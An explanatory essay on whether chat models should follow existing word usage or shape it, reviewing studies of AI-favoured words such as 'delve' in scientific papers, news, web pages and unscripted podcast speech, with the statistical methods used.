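# Should language models follow existing word usage or shape how concepts are used?

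## What it means for a model to follow usage or to shape it

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer people in conversation. More than a billion people now use chat models, most of them through a few companies' products, and the answers end up in letters, school essays, news summaries and scientific papers. Almost every word in those answers had an alternative. A model can write that a study "shows" or "underscores" something, and it can call the same crowd "protesters" or "rioters". Few people open a dictionary in a given week, so the word choices of a few chat models reach more readers than those of any dictionary.

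Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe language as a shared codebook that a community maintains by using it. Each word is an index to content that speakers hold in their own heads. They argue that language models have now joined that community, and they cite research in which words that ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release. If so, developers face a choice that hardly mattered while language models had few readers. They can have a model use words as people already do, or as people ought to, and so help to change the language. They also have to decide whether the model should take a side when people disagree about a word.

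Unlike a newspaper columnist, who is one voice among thousands, a model repeats its favorite words in millions of conversations. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond to risky requests as "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people send it messages. The same reasoning applies to a model's choice of words.

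### Frequency, meaning and disputed application

Public discussion of how AI is changing language runs together three things that need separate evidence.

A frequency change happens when a word becomes more or less common while its meaning stays the same. The usual example is "delve". Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* that its use surged in scientific papers after 2022 and had dropped sharply by 2025. Delving into a dataset meant the same thing in 2024 as it had in 2019. "Delve" is an AI-favoured word, one that chat models produce much more often than people do in comparable text. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave an OpenAI model the first halves of 100,000 sentences from English news and compared its continuations with equally long stretches of the originals. "Emphasize" appeared in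 5,180 of the model's continuations and in 16 of the human ones.

A meaning change happens when people start to use a word in a different sense or apply it to different things. "Delve" changed meaning centuries before computers. It once meant digging with a spade, and most people now meet it only in the figurative sense of looking into a subject.

The remaining case is a dispute over what a word should apply to. Suppose a crowd of protesters smashes the windows of a closed bank and hurts nobody. Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the protest was violent, because they have different concepts of violence, that is, different ways of sorting events into violent and nonviolent. "Violent" is also a contested word, because its correct application is part of a political dispute. Classing the protest as violent helps justify a harsher police response.

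Word frequency is a poor measure of disputes of this kind. Both camps may use "violent" equally often, and a model could change what the word covers for millions of readers without changing how often it is used. A model could also double the frequency of "underscore" without changing anyone's concepts. Research so far has focused heavily on what is easy to count. Juzek observes that existing analyses of AI-associated shifts concern prevalence, not meaning.

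People also disagree about how to apply words more often than they notice. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of ordinary nouns such as "penguin", which found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people. Each person assumed that the others shared their meaning. A word's "existing usage" is therefore often several usages, even when the word isn't political.

### How a chat model comes to choose its words

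A chat model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and selects one, usually one of the most probable. Its wording habits come from whatever shaped those probabilities.

Training starts with a very large body of text. The model predicts each token from those before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the token the author wrote more probable. For a text w₁, …, wₙ, this means raising the sum of log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over all positions t. If authors write "the results show" fifty times as often as "the results underscore", the model learns roughly those odds. At this stage the model reproduces the usage of the people whose writing the developer chose to include, and hardly anyone makes decisions about individual words.

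The developer then turns this predictor into an assistant, partly by giving it sample answers to imitate and partly through preference training, in which the model learns to produce answers that human or automated raters score higher. Because raters judge whole answers, the model also learns the word choices in the answers they prefer. Juzek notes that this stage optimises for whatever annotators tend to reward as well as for correctness, so a word that makes an answer sound careful or sophisticated can become more common even if no rater specifically favoured it. Experiments on preference training can test how much of the AI-favoured vocabulary comes from this stage.

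OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training led the company's models to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Staff compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not, and found that the reward meant to encourage a playful style had scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit then spread to answers where nobody had selected the personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contained the tic and some of the model's own answers became examples for later training, making the next model more likely to produce it.

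Nobody at OpenAI had chosen the word "goblin". Once staff noticed it, they deliberately discouraged it by removing the reward for it and filtering creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before they found the cause, so for Codex, the company's coding tool, they added a written instruction to limit the word's use.

Developers can also deliberately use written principles in training. Anthropic reports that it uses its constitution at various stages of training and that Claude uses the document to generate synthetic training data. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the uses include ranking responses. So a line about terminology in such a document can change how likely the model is to use particular words before any conversation begins.

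Written instructions also guide a model during a conversation, through the system prompt, a text that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the user's messages. The prompt of 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells the model to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", because they come off as disingenuous, and stock phrases such as "worth noting". The same three words appear in the prompt for another model, Claude Fable 5.1. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reads that line as a response to a common complaint about Claude's style. He also concludes that Anthropic leaves crucial parts of its prompts unpublished, though his evidence is largely the model's own account of its instructions, which may be unreliable. If he is right, outsiders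 can inspect only some of the company's decisions about words.

Finally, users can change how a model speaks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the February 2025 version, since revised, a request to speak like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing, even if the user never mentions swearing (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic likewise lets users switch on crude language. Unlike a line in a system prompt, which affects everyone who uses the product, these choices affect one person's conversations.

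People make deliberate choices about particular words when they write a system prompt, include a principle about terminology in training, filter training data for a word, or ask for a style. But most of a model's vocabulary is a by-product of decisions about which texts to collect and which answers to reward.

### Following, steering and neutrality

A model with a policy of following uses words as the relevant speakers already use them. A model with a policy of steering uses words in ways intended to spread a better usage or a better concept. A neutral model doesn't take sides where groups of speakers use a word differently.

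Suppose that, in the earlier example of the broken bank windows, most people in the user's country would call the protest violent but a sizeable minority would not. The user asks for a one-sentence summary.

| Policy | What the model writes | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Following | "The protest turned violent when the crowd broke the bank's windows." | Most of the relevant speakers apply the word here. |
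| Steering | "The protest was non-violent, although the crowd broke the bank's windows." | The developer thinks people should keep "violence" for harm to people, and wants that usage to spread. |
| Neutrality | "The crowd broke the bank's windows and hurt nobody." | Speakers divide over the word, so the model leaves it out. |

The neutral model could also have kept the word and reported the split, writing that some call the damage violence and others do not.

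A model that follows usage and a model that steers it can write the same sentence. A developer who believes that "violence" ought to cover the destruction of property would have a steering model write the first sentence in the table. The difference appears when usage changes. If most speakers stopped calling broken windows violence, a following model would change its sentence, but a steering model would keep it until its developer changed their mind.

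Each definition also leaves a question open, and much of the argument about these policies is over how to answer it. A model that follows usage needs a rule for whose usage counts: the user's, that of the user's country, that of the lawyers and police officers who need the word for their work, or that of everyone who speaks the language. A model that steers usage needs a standard for "better" and somebody to apply it. A neutral model needs a rule for which disagreements are large or serious enough to count. If "penguin" has several meanings among any 100 people, a model that declined to take sides over every difference could barely write a sentence.

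Unintended influence is a change in people's usage that a model causes without anyone having planned it. For example, the model might call the protest violent only because raters liked vivid summaries, and readers might gradually start to apply the word to property damage. Usage would then have changed although no one had set out to follow it or steer it. The spread of "delve" looks like an example, since no one has shown that a developer wanted it. It is unclear whether the goblins are another, because OpenAI measured what its models wrote, not whether users began mentioning the creatures in their own writing.

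A developer can deliberately choose a model's words without trying to steer how other people use them. Anthropic banned "genuinely" because of how it makes Claude's answers come across, and does not claim that people in general should drop the word. If users did drop it after months of reading Claude, that influence would be unintended.

Developers can mix the policies, as Anthropic does. It wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible, and lets businesses that build on the model change that default. The constitution comes closer to following existing usage on moral vocabulary. When Anthropic uses an ethical term there without further explanation, it means whatever the term normally means in that context, and it does not want Claude to delay decisions until someone has defined "goodness" or "virtue". That works well enough while speakers broadly agree on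 what the normal meaning covers, but in the case of the bank windows they disagree about the normal meaning of "violent".

### What evidence can settle

A descriptive statement about a word says how people use it, and a prescriptive one says how they should. *BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (2024) describes current usage and takes no position on what words should mean. It offers its data as a tool for conceptual engineering, the philosophical project of assessing concepts and proposing better ones.

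The claim that models should use words as people do is a prescription for developers, even though it can look descriptive, and no amount of data about usage can establish it. Word counts can show whether and when usage changed. Bekkerman and colleagues, for example, tested for each of 14,484 words whether its yearly frequency changed course after 2022. But researchers can't tell from counts alone whether a scientist picked up a word from a chat model or pasted in a paragraph the model wrote. Recordings of unscripted speech are closer to people's own habits, but a rise in a word's use after a product launch doesn't show that the product caused it. To show cause, researchers have to run experiments that expose only some people to a model's wording, then compare what both groups write or say. The record of dictionaries and language academies helps show whether authorities can change usage deliberately,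 and so whether steering by models might work. Deciding whether a model should steer usage, even if it can, requires arguments about what makes one usage better than another and who has the standing to decide.

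## Word counts in written text before and after chatbots

Most of the evidence that chat models are changing people's language comes from comparing word counts in texts from before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some words have almost certainly become much more common, but it is harder to tell whether people now write differently themselves or use models to write more of their text.

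### How researchers identify an AI-favoured word

Comparing what a model and a person write from the same starting point is a more reliable way to find words that sound like ChatGPT than listing them from memory. A researcher making such a list will probably remember "tapestry" and overlook "additionally". Juzek made this comparison using the halved news sentences described earlier. They dated from 2020 and 2021, so the journalists could not have used ChatGPT.

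Juzek took a 12-word stretch of each continuation and recorded whether a given word appeared in it, ignoring repeats. If c is the number of continuations that contain the word, and N is the number of continuations, the word's estimated prevalence is

(c + ½) / (N + 1)

The log prevalence ratio is the natural logarithm of the model's prevalence divided by the human prevalence. "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 model continuations and 16 human ones. N is the same for both and cancels out, so the log ratio is ln(5180.5 / 16.5), or about 5.75. This means the model used "emphasize" about 314 times as often as the journalists did. A log ratio of zero would mean equal use, and a negative one would mean the model used the word less often than the journalists did.

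Adding 0.5 to each count prevents division by zero. "Additionally" appeared in 421 model continuations and no human ones, so its ratio is ln(421.5 / 0.5), or 6.74, the highest in English. If a single journalist had used the word, the ratio would have been 5.64, below that of "emphasize". The exact order at the top of such a list therefore means little. Juzek limits the problem by ignoring words that appear in fewer than 20 of the model's continuations.

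A ratio also exaggerates how much rare words matter to a reader. "Emphasize" appeared in about 5% of the model's continuations and "additionally" in only 0.4%, so a reader would see "emphasize" far more often despite its lower ratio.

The list also depends on the model. Juzek used GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and then repeated the exercise with other companies' models. The GPT ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from Anthropic's Claude Haiku but only 0.46 with the one from Google's Gemini, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of the words labelled "AI-favoured" are therefore favoured by GPT rather than by language models in general.

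Researchers can also study published text without testing a model. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) did this with 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Much of the later counting builds on their method, which they adapted from excess mortality, the number of deaths in a pandemic beyond what earlier years would predict. For each word, they took the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022 and extended the trend in a straight line to 2024. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected it. They then compared the expected 2024 share, h, with the actual share, p.

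The ratio of observed to expected frequency (p/h) is useful for finding rare words whose use increased. For example, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The difference (p − h) is better for common words such as "potential", which appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected.

Vocabulary changes every year, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same test on earlier years. They found 190 excess words in 2021, when many papers were about COVID, and 454 in 2024. Nearly all the 2021 words were content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the 454 were style words that could appear in a paper on any subject, and two-thirds of those were verbs. A new disease explains the rise in content words, but it's hard to think of a discovery that would make scientists in every field use style words like "showcasing" more often.

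### Most papers, but few words

Kobak and colleagues also used the excess words to estimate how many abstracts a model had helped to write. If "potential" appears in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, then a model helped write at least 5.2% of abstracts, provided nothing else made the word more popular. They combined many such words to raise the minimum to 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. The true share had to be higher, since a model can edit an abstract without leaving any of the excess words.

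Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, worked out how much higher. Suppose that authors used a model for a share β of papers, and that a marker word appears in a share m of those papers and a share h of the rest. Then

p = (1 − β)h + βm, and so β = (p − h) / (m − h)

Nobody can observe m directly, but it can't exceed 1, so β must be at least (p − h) / (1 − h). The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, whereas the earlier trend predicted 33%. That gives 0.17 / 0.67, so authors used a model for at least 25% of abstracts. With a large enough set of marker words, almost every model-assisted abstract contains at least one of them, so m is close to 1 and the minimum is a good estimate of β.

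Holzwarth and colleagues applied this method to 1.19 million full papers. By December 2025, 89% of papers showed signs of a model's help, as did 68% of abstracts analyzed on their own. For 2024, the method puts the share of abstracts at 31%, more than double the earlier minimum estimate of 13.5%. Both estimates use the same marker words, so most of the difference comes from how the share is calculated.

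The 89% figure includes every paper that a model helped with in any part, so it doesn't mean that models wrote 89% of the text. In samples of equal length, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. For 2025 as a whole, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated a share of 28% for papers from the UK and 85% for those from South Korea. Before 2023, authors in countries where most people are not native English speakers used the marker words much less than authors elsewhere, but by 2025 the two groups used them about equally often.

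If nine in ten recent biomedical papers contain text that a model wrote or edited, a developer who wants a model to follow existing usage can't find out how scientists use words just by collecting recent papers. A model trained on those papers would partly be following the usage of earlier models.

Only a small part of the vocabulary has changed, however. Bekkerman and colleagues tracked 14,484 common English words through 2.5 million full papers from five disciplines and found that about 7% had changed in frequency: 796 surged after 2022, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then dropped. Computer science changed most and mathematics least. The surging words are about twice as frequent in abstracts as in the body of a paper. But in the papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, the rate of these words rose by about 130% in both places between 2015 and 2025, which suggests that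 researchers don't use models mainly to polish their abstracts.

### News and the open web

Scientists are unusual writers, and many write in a second language. Juzek's study of 34 languages tests whether the same words have spread in the news. For each language, Juzek took the 20 content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) with the highest log prevalence ratios and compared their frequency in 2020–2021 with that in 2023–2024. As a control, Juzek chose 20 words that the model and the journalists had used about equally often.

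The AI-favoured words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, and their use rose by an average of 15.1% across all 34. Use of the control words fell by an average of 4.5%. In the ten languages with records back to 2012, use of a selection of AI-favoured words stayed fairly stable until 2022 and then climbed. Many had already been rising slowly, so models may have sped up existing trends.

The changes varied widely by language. The AI-favoured words rose by 88.9% in Romanian and 25.5% in English, and fell by 33.2% in Persian. The news collection doesn't record which outlet each sentence came from, so a change in the mix of websites could produce a rise or a fall without any journalist changing their style. The average rise also shrinks to 9.9% when less extreme words are included, by using the top 50 instead of the top 20. The data end in 2024, and Juzek presents the link with AI as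 a correlation.

The lists are similar across languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" rank among the model's 200 most overused content words in 24 of the 34 languages. A chat model can spread the same word preference in dozens of unrelated languages at once, whereas a newspaper's house style affects one language at a time.

Even in English, the rise in news was much smaller than in scientific papers. Juzek suggests that journalists are usually very proficient in the language they write in and so need less help from a model. This explanation fits the gap between British and South Korean papers.

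The best recent figures for the web as a whole come from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. The researchers ran a sample of 490,000 English-language pages from a public web archive, covering January 2021 to July 2026, through a detector, a model trained to tell AI-written text from human text. In July 2026 the detector flagged 10% of pages as substantially written or edited by AI. It flagged 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date.

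The detector flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, and the Pew Research Center considers most of those flags false alarms. If that error rate has held, roughly a tenth of the pages flagged in July 2026 are also false alarms. The researchers ran 62,370 pages through a second detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of them, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance because both classify most pages as human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. The detectors are accurate enough to show a trend, but not to judge an individual page.

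Bestvater and colleagues also counted 27 AI-favoured words and phrases directly, along with punctuation. The word and dash counts below cover pages published since ChatGPT's release, and the last column covers all pages with a .com address.

| Period | AI-favoured vocabulary per 10,000 words | Em dashes per 10,000 words | Share of .com pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 1.6% |
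| Late 2023 | 21.4 | 4.2 | 2.8% |
| Early 2024 | 25.7 | 5.3 | 3.8% |
| Late 2024 | 23.6 | 4.6 | 4.7% |
| Early 2025 | 24.8 | 6.3 | 5.5% |
| Late 2025 | 28.2 | 8.6 | 6.6% |
| Early 2026 | 26.0 | 11.2 | 9.4% |

Nearly all of the rise in words typical of AI-written text came between early 2023 and early 2024, after which their frequency levelled off. Over the next two years, the share of .com pages flagged as AI-written more than doubled, and so did the frequency of em dashes. The plateau may hide a fall in the use of these words in the newest writing, since each sample also includes pages up to three years old.

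### "Delve" and the ageing of word lists

The history of "delve", the most famous AI-favoured word, helps explain the plateau. The word was almost absent from scientific papers before 2023. According to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026), it peaked at 0.3% of abstracts in the journals of MDPI, a large open-access publisher, in 2024 and fell to 0.1% in 2025. "Enhance", which has attracted much less attention, rose from 3.1% of abstracts in 2021 to 11.6% in 2025.

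Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words by month in every abstract posted on arXiv between 2018 and 2024, about 1.3 million abstracts. Use of "delve" and "intricate" began to fall around April 2024, just after several research teams had publicly identified such words as signs of ChatGPT use. Use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising.

Geng and Trotta conclude that authors had started to avoid words with a bad reputation. Another team had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, but OpenAI released that model in May 2024, after the decline had begun. "Significant" also fits Geng and Trotta's explanation, because it is too ordinary to make a reader suspicious. But *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Both explanations are probably right for different periods. The timing suggests that authors caused the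 decline in the spring of 2024, but newer models could account for much of the steep fall in 2025.

If Geng and Trotta are right, the early decline of "delve" is one of the few signs in written text that chat models led people to change their own word choices, in this case by dropping a word. That matters for steering because it suggests that people may turn against a word once they associate it with a chatbot. It doesn't mean that they stopped using the chatbot, since "underscore" rose from 1.6% of MDPI abstracts in 2024 to 2.5% in 2025 while "delve" was disappearing.

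A list of words that mark chatbot text goes out of date as models change. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compares the vocabulary of six models from 2024 with that of six from 2026. A statistical analysis put all of the 2024 models on one side of its main dividing line and five of the six 2026 models on the other. The older models tended to write formally, with many abstract nouns. The newer ones favoured words such as "because", "truth", "real", "is" and "not", which suit a direct, argumentative style.

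Geng and Trotta recommended tracking very common words, which authors are less likely to notice and remove. One of their examples was the steady decline of "is" and "are" in abstracts, which they attributed to ChatGPT's tendency to avoid those words. But "is" and "are" are among the words that distinguish the 2026 models from the older ones. If authors switch to the newer models, the decline could slow or reverse, and a researcher using the old measure would wrongly conclude that authors had stopped using AI.

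### Whether the new words push out old ones

If "crucial" becomes more common, writers may simply be using it instead of "essential" to make the same points. Galpin, Anderson and Juzek (2025), in *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English*, tested this with 32 words that earlier research had linked to AI. They found synonyms for these words in the Merriam-Webster thesaurus, then measured how often the words and their synonyms appeared in PubMed abstracts in 2020 and 2024.

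In most cases, the synonyms became more common too. "Crucial" rose alongside "critical" and "essential", and "underscore" alongside "emphasize" and "highlight". Galpin and colleagues conclude that the new words are additions, so abstracts now contain more sentences saying that something is crucial or deserves emphasis. If so, writers have changed what they say about their work as well as which words they pick. These counts don't measure meaning, so they can't show whether "crucial" has lost some of its force as a result.

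The thesaurus offered many synonyms that scientists would not use, such as "surf" for "delve", so the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to choose the five most relevant to academic writing. This weakens the test, because a chat model may well have picked words that chat models tend to produce, which would make the synonyms more likely to become more common.

Word frequencies are also shares of a whole, so other words must have become less frequent. "Important" fell significantly, even though it is a synonym of "crucial". The words that declined most clearly in Bekkerman and colleagues' papers include "good", "show", "happen" and "bigger", and "thus" fell from 4.8% of MDPI abstracts in 2021 to 2.6% in 2025. Formal words therefore seem to be replacing some plainer ones. But Galpin and colleagues looked for sudden falls to match the sudden rises and found none. They identified 13 words that had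 declined in PubMed and were also less common in abstracts that ChatGPT had rewritten, and many of these had risen and fallen for decades. The declines appear to be small and spread over many words.

### Whether writing is becoming more alike

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* that people's writing has become more alike in other ways too, which would make the spread of a few hundred fashionable words matter more. Their study, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts. To track change over time, they used stories from Reddit, local news articles from the American network Patch and computer science abstracts from arXiv. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and calculated how much the scores varied each month.

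After ChatGPT's release, the variation declined in all three collections. On arXiv it had already been falling, but it then fell more than twice as fast. Reddit had shown no clear trend before. Only the Patch articles show the sharp drop at ChatGPT's release described in *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), Scimex's summary for journalists. The decline that followed on Patch was barely significant.

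To link the decline to AI, Sourati and colleagues tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped predict variation in later months. It did for arXiv and Reddit but not for Patch. This test is the weakest part of the study, partly because the Reddit result relies on a delay of up to 20 months in a series of only 83 months. The researchers also estimated the share of AI-written texts with a detector called Binoculars. When Geng and Trotta tried it on arXiv abstracts, it gave similar scores to the originals and to versions that GPT-4o mini had revised.

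An experiment in the same study provides better evidence of cause. Sourati and colleagues had three models, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, polish texts that people wrote before ChatGPT. The texts kept almost the same meaning but became more alike, with variation in complexity falling by 21% to 50%, depending on the texts and the model.

Bekkerman and colleagues looked for a loss of lexical diversity by sliding a 50-word window through each paper and calculating the proportion of different words in each window. None of the five disciplines showed a significant break after 2022. With only 11 yearly figures, three of them from after 2022, the test could detect only a large break. Still, the estimated change was towards more diversity in all five.

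Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, which covers all 14,262 papers since 1982 from a leading conference on how people use computers. The vocabulary became more varied in recent years, while the prose became harder to read. The researchers also tested directly whether papers shared more phrases with one another. The overlap began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, but had returned to its historical level by 2026.

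These findings conflict less than they seem, because lexical diversity concerns the words within one text, while Sourati and colleagues measured differences between texts. Suppose one writer's typical 50-word passage contains 35 different words and another's contains 40. If a model edits both passages so that each contains 40, the average diversity rises but this difference between the writers disappears. A chat model could therefore enrich most people's vocabulary and still make them sound alike. Only the phrase-sharing test at the conference bears directly on similarity between texts, and its result suggests that at least one kind of convergence was temporary.

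### Pasted text and changed habits

Word counts can't separate changed habits from pasted text, as the formula used by Holzwarth and colleagues shows. In the formula, the observed frequency of a word depends both on how many authors use a model and on how often people choose the word unaided. Because one observed frequency isn't enough to calculate both, the researchers had to assume that unaided writing continued along its old trend in order to estimate model use. To measure changes in unaided writing instead, a researcher would already need to know the amount of model use.

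The word "these" rose to 50% of abstracts when the trend predicted 33%. A model could have caused this by editing a quarter of the abstracts and putting "these" in every one, while all other authors wrote as before. The count would be the same if nobody had used a model and scientists had grown fonder of the word.

Other evidence also favors direct use of language models as the explanation for most of the rise in science. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of researchers said they used these models for help with writing. The marker words also often appear in the same papers. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), 59.3% of the biomedical papers that contained "delve" in 2024 also contained "underscore", up from 1.3% in 2022. A scientist who had picked up one word from reading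 wouldn't necessarily pick up the other, but a model that edits a whole paper can easily insert both. Kobak and colleagues likewise expect borrowing by human writers to have a much smaller and slower effect.

That leaves room for some borrowing, and more each year. As people read more AI text, the trend from before 2023 becomes a poorer guide to unaided writing, whether they copy the AI style or deliberately avoid it. A better detector wouldn't solve this, because it would misclassify the writing of anyone who had fully absorbed a chat model's style. Researchers need settings in which people can't paste in AI text, such as unscripted conversation, where *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) also reports a rise in "delve".

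## Speech recordings and experiments on people

Unscripted speech is a better test of people's habits than writing, because writing can include text pasted from a language model. If someone says "delve" while answering an unexpected question, the word is part of their vocabulary, wherever they picked it up.

Much public speech fails this test because the speaker is reading aloud. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* counts the phrase "I rise to speak" in the official record of the British Parliament. Members used it 601 times in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 times in the same period of 2024 and 227 in 2023. A general election interrupted Parliament in 2024, so 2023 is the fairer comparison, and use of the phrase more than doubled from that year to 2025. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that many colleagues draft speeches with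 ChatGPT, which often opens with those words. *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, from the Swedish technical university Chalmers, describes MPs using AI for written motions without disclosing it. Both are signs that politicians use chat models as a tool, but they don't show how MPs talk in ordinary conversation.

A stricter test comes from *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Germany. Press reports such as Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation* draw on an older version, which combined podcasts with academic talks on YouTube. The July 2026 version bases its main analysis on podcasts alone, screens them more carefully and adds an experiment. It also covers a long enough period to show some of the words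 becoming less common.

### Finding speech that nobody scripted

Yakura and colleagues started with 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. Using software that tells speakers apart, they kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns at least four times in the middle ten minutes. Because two hosts can still read from a script, three people listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how spontaneous each one sounded, judging only by hesitations, repetitions, corrections and fillers such as "um". The researchers then used these ratings to train a classifier, which was about 90% accurate at the cut-off they chose. This left 824,634 episodes.

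The researchers also transcribed every episode with the same speech recognition model. They had found a sudden rise in "um" in YouTube's own transcripts from around May 2020, probably because YouTube had switched to software that includes filler words. Anyone relying on those transcripts could have mistaken the rise for a change in how people talk.

The screening could miss an episode that opens with the host reading an introduction written by ChatGPT, because the classifier scores only the middle of each episode. The word counts cover whole episodes, so they would include that introduction, where a phrase like "today we delve into" would fit naturally.

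### Estimating how people would have talked without ChatGPT

To decide which words to follow, Yakura and colleagues had three of OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024 edit scientific abstracts, most of them written before ChatGPT. For each word, they compared the share of edited abstracts that contained it, p(GPT), with the share of originals that did, p(human). The word's "GPT score" is the difference in log odds:

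ln[p(GPT) / (1 − p(GPT))] − ln[p(human) / (1 − p(human))]

A score of zero means that editing leaves the word about as common as before. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, so the odds of finding it in an abstract were more than 50 times as high after editing.

Podcasters might have said "delve" more often after November 2022 even without ChatGPT. To estimate what would have happened without it, Yakura and colleagues used the synthetic control method, which economists developed to study events that happen only once. For example, to measure the effect of an anti-smoking programme in California, economists built a stand-in for the state from a weighted mix of other American states whose combined smoking rates had matched California's before the programme began. Yakura and colleagues built stand-ins for words in the same way, from weighted mixes of other words whose combined usage had followed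 the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

For each AI-favoured word, they began with a pool of words that ChatGPT probably hadn't affected. They kept only words with GPT scores near zero and threw out the 20 words closest in meaning to the target, since a podcaster who takes up "delve" may say "explore" less. From the rest, they picked the 100 "donor" words whose monthly frequency had been most similar to the target's in the six years before ChatGPT's release. They then gave each donor a weight, so that the weighted average followed the target as closely as possible over those six years:

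ŷₜ = w₁y₁,ₜ + w₂y₂,ₜ + … + w₁₀₀y₁₀₀,ₜ

Here yⱼ,ₜ is the log frequency of donor word j in month t. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. With the weights fixed, the researchers used the donors' actual frequencies after November 2022 to calculate how common the target word would have been without ChatGPT. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is the difference between the word's actual frequency and this figure.

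For "delve" in science and technology podcasts, the mix was 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma", 11% "Mars" and the rest six other words. These words have little to do with "delve" or with each other. It matters only that their combined frequency rose and fell with that of "delve", and that ChatGPT doesn't use them unusually often.

Even when a word and its synthetic control match well, they can diverge by chance. The researchers therefore built a synthetic control for each of the 100 donor words and measured how much worse each match became after ChatGPT's release. None worsened as much as the match for "delve", which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest the test can produce with 100 comparisons.

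The method can still go wrong if ChatGPT influenced the donor words too. Yakura and colleagues admit they can't rule this out, since a chat model might affect all of a person's vocabulary to some degree. The gap would then measure how much more ChatGPT changed the use of "delve" than the use of the donor words.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release and in the last six months of the data. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

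| Podcasts | December 2023 to May 2024 | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
| All categories | +9% (−15% to +32%) | −35% (−57% to −7%) |
| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | −38% (−68% to +13%) |

The rise was clearest in science and technology, where people probably read the most AI-edited text, and there was no sign of it in sports. When the researchers removed the ten science and technology podcasts that used "delve" most, the word's frequency still rose by a factor of about 1.5, the same as with them included, so a few enthusiasts weren't responsible for the rise.

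By the winter of 2025–26, the estimate for every group was below zero. The extra use of "delve" had gone, but it's less certain that people now say the word less than they would have if ChatGPT had never existed. Only the interval for all categories combined excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. A synthetic control also becomes less reliable over time, because "arc" and "dose" may not keep moving with "delve" for more than three years.

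In the 2025 version of the study, Yakura and colleagues wrote that AI-generated traits were "irreversibly" embedded in human culture. But in their newer data, use of "delve" and "underscore" has fallen back, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their earlier levels.

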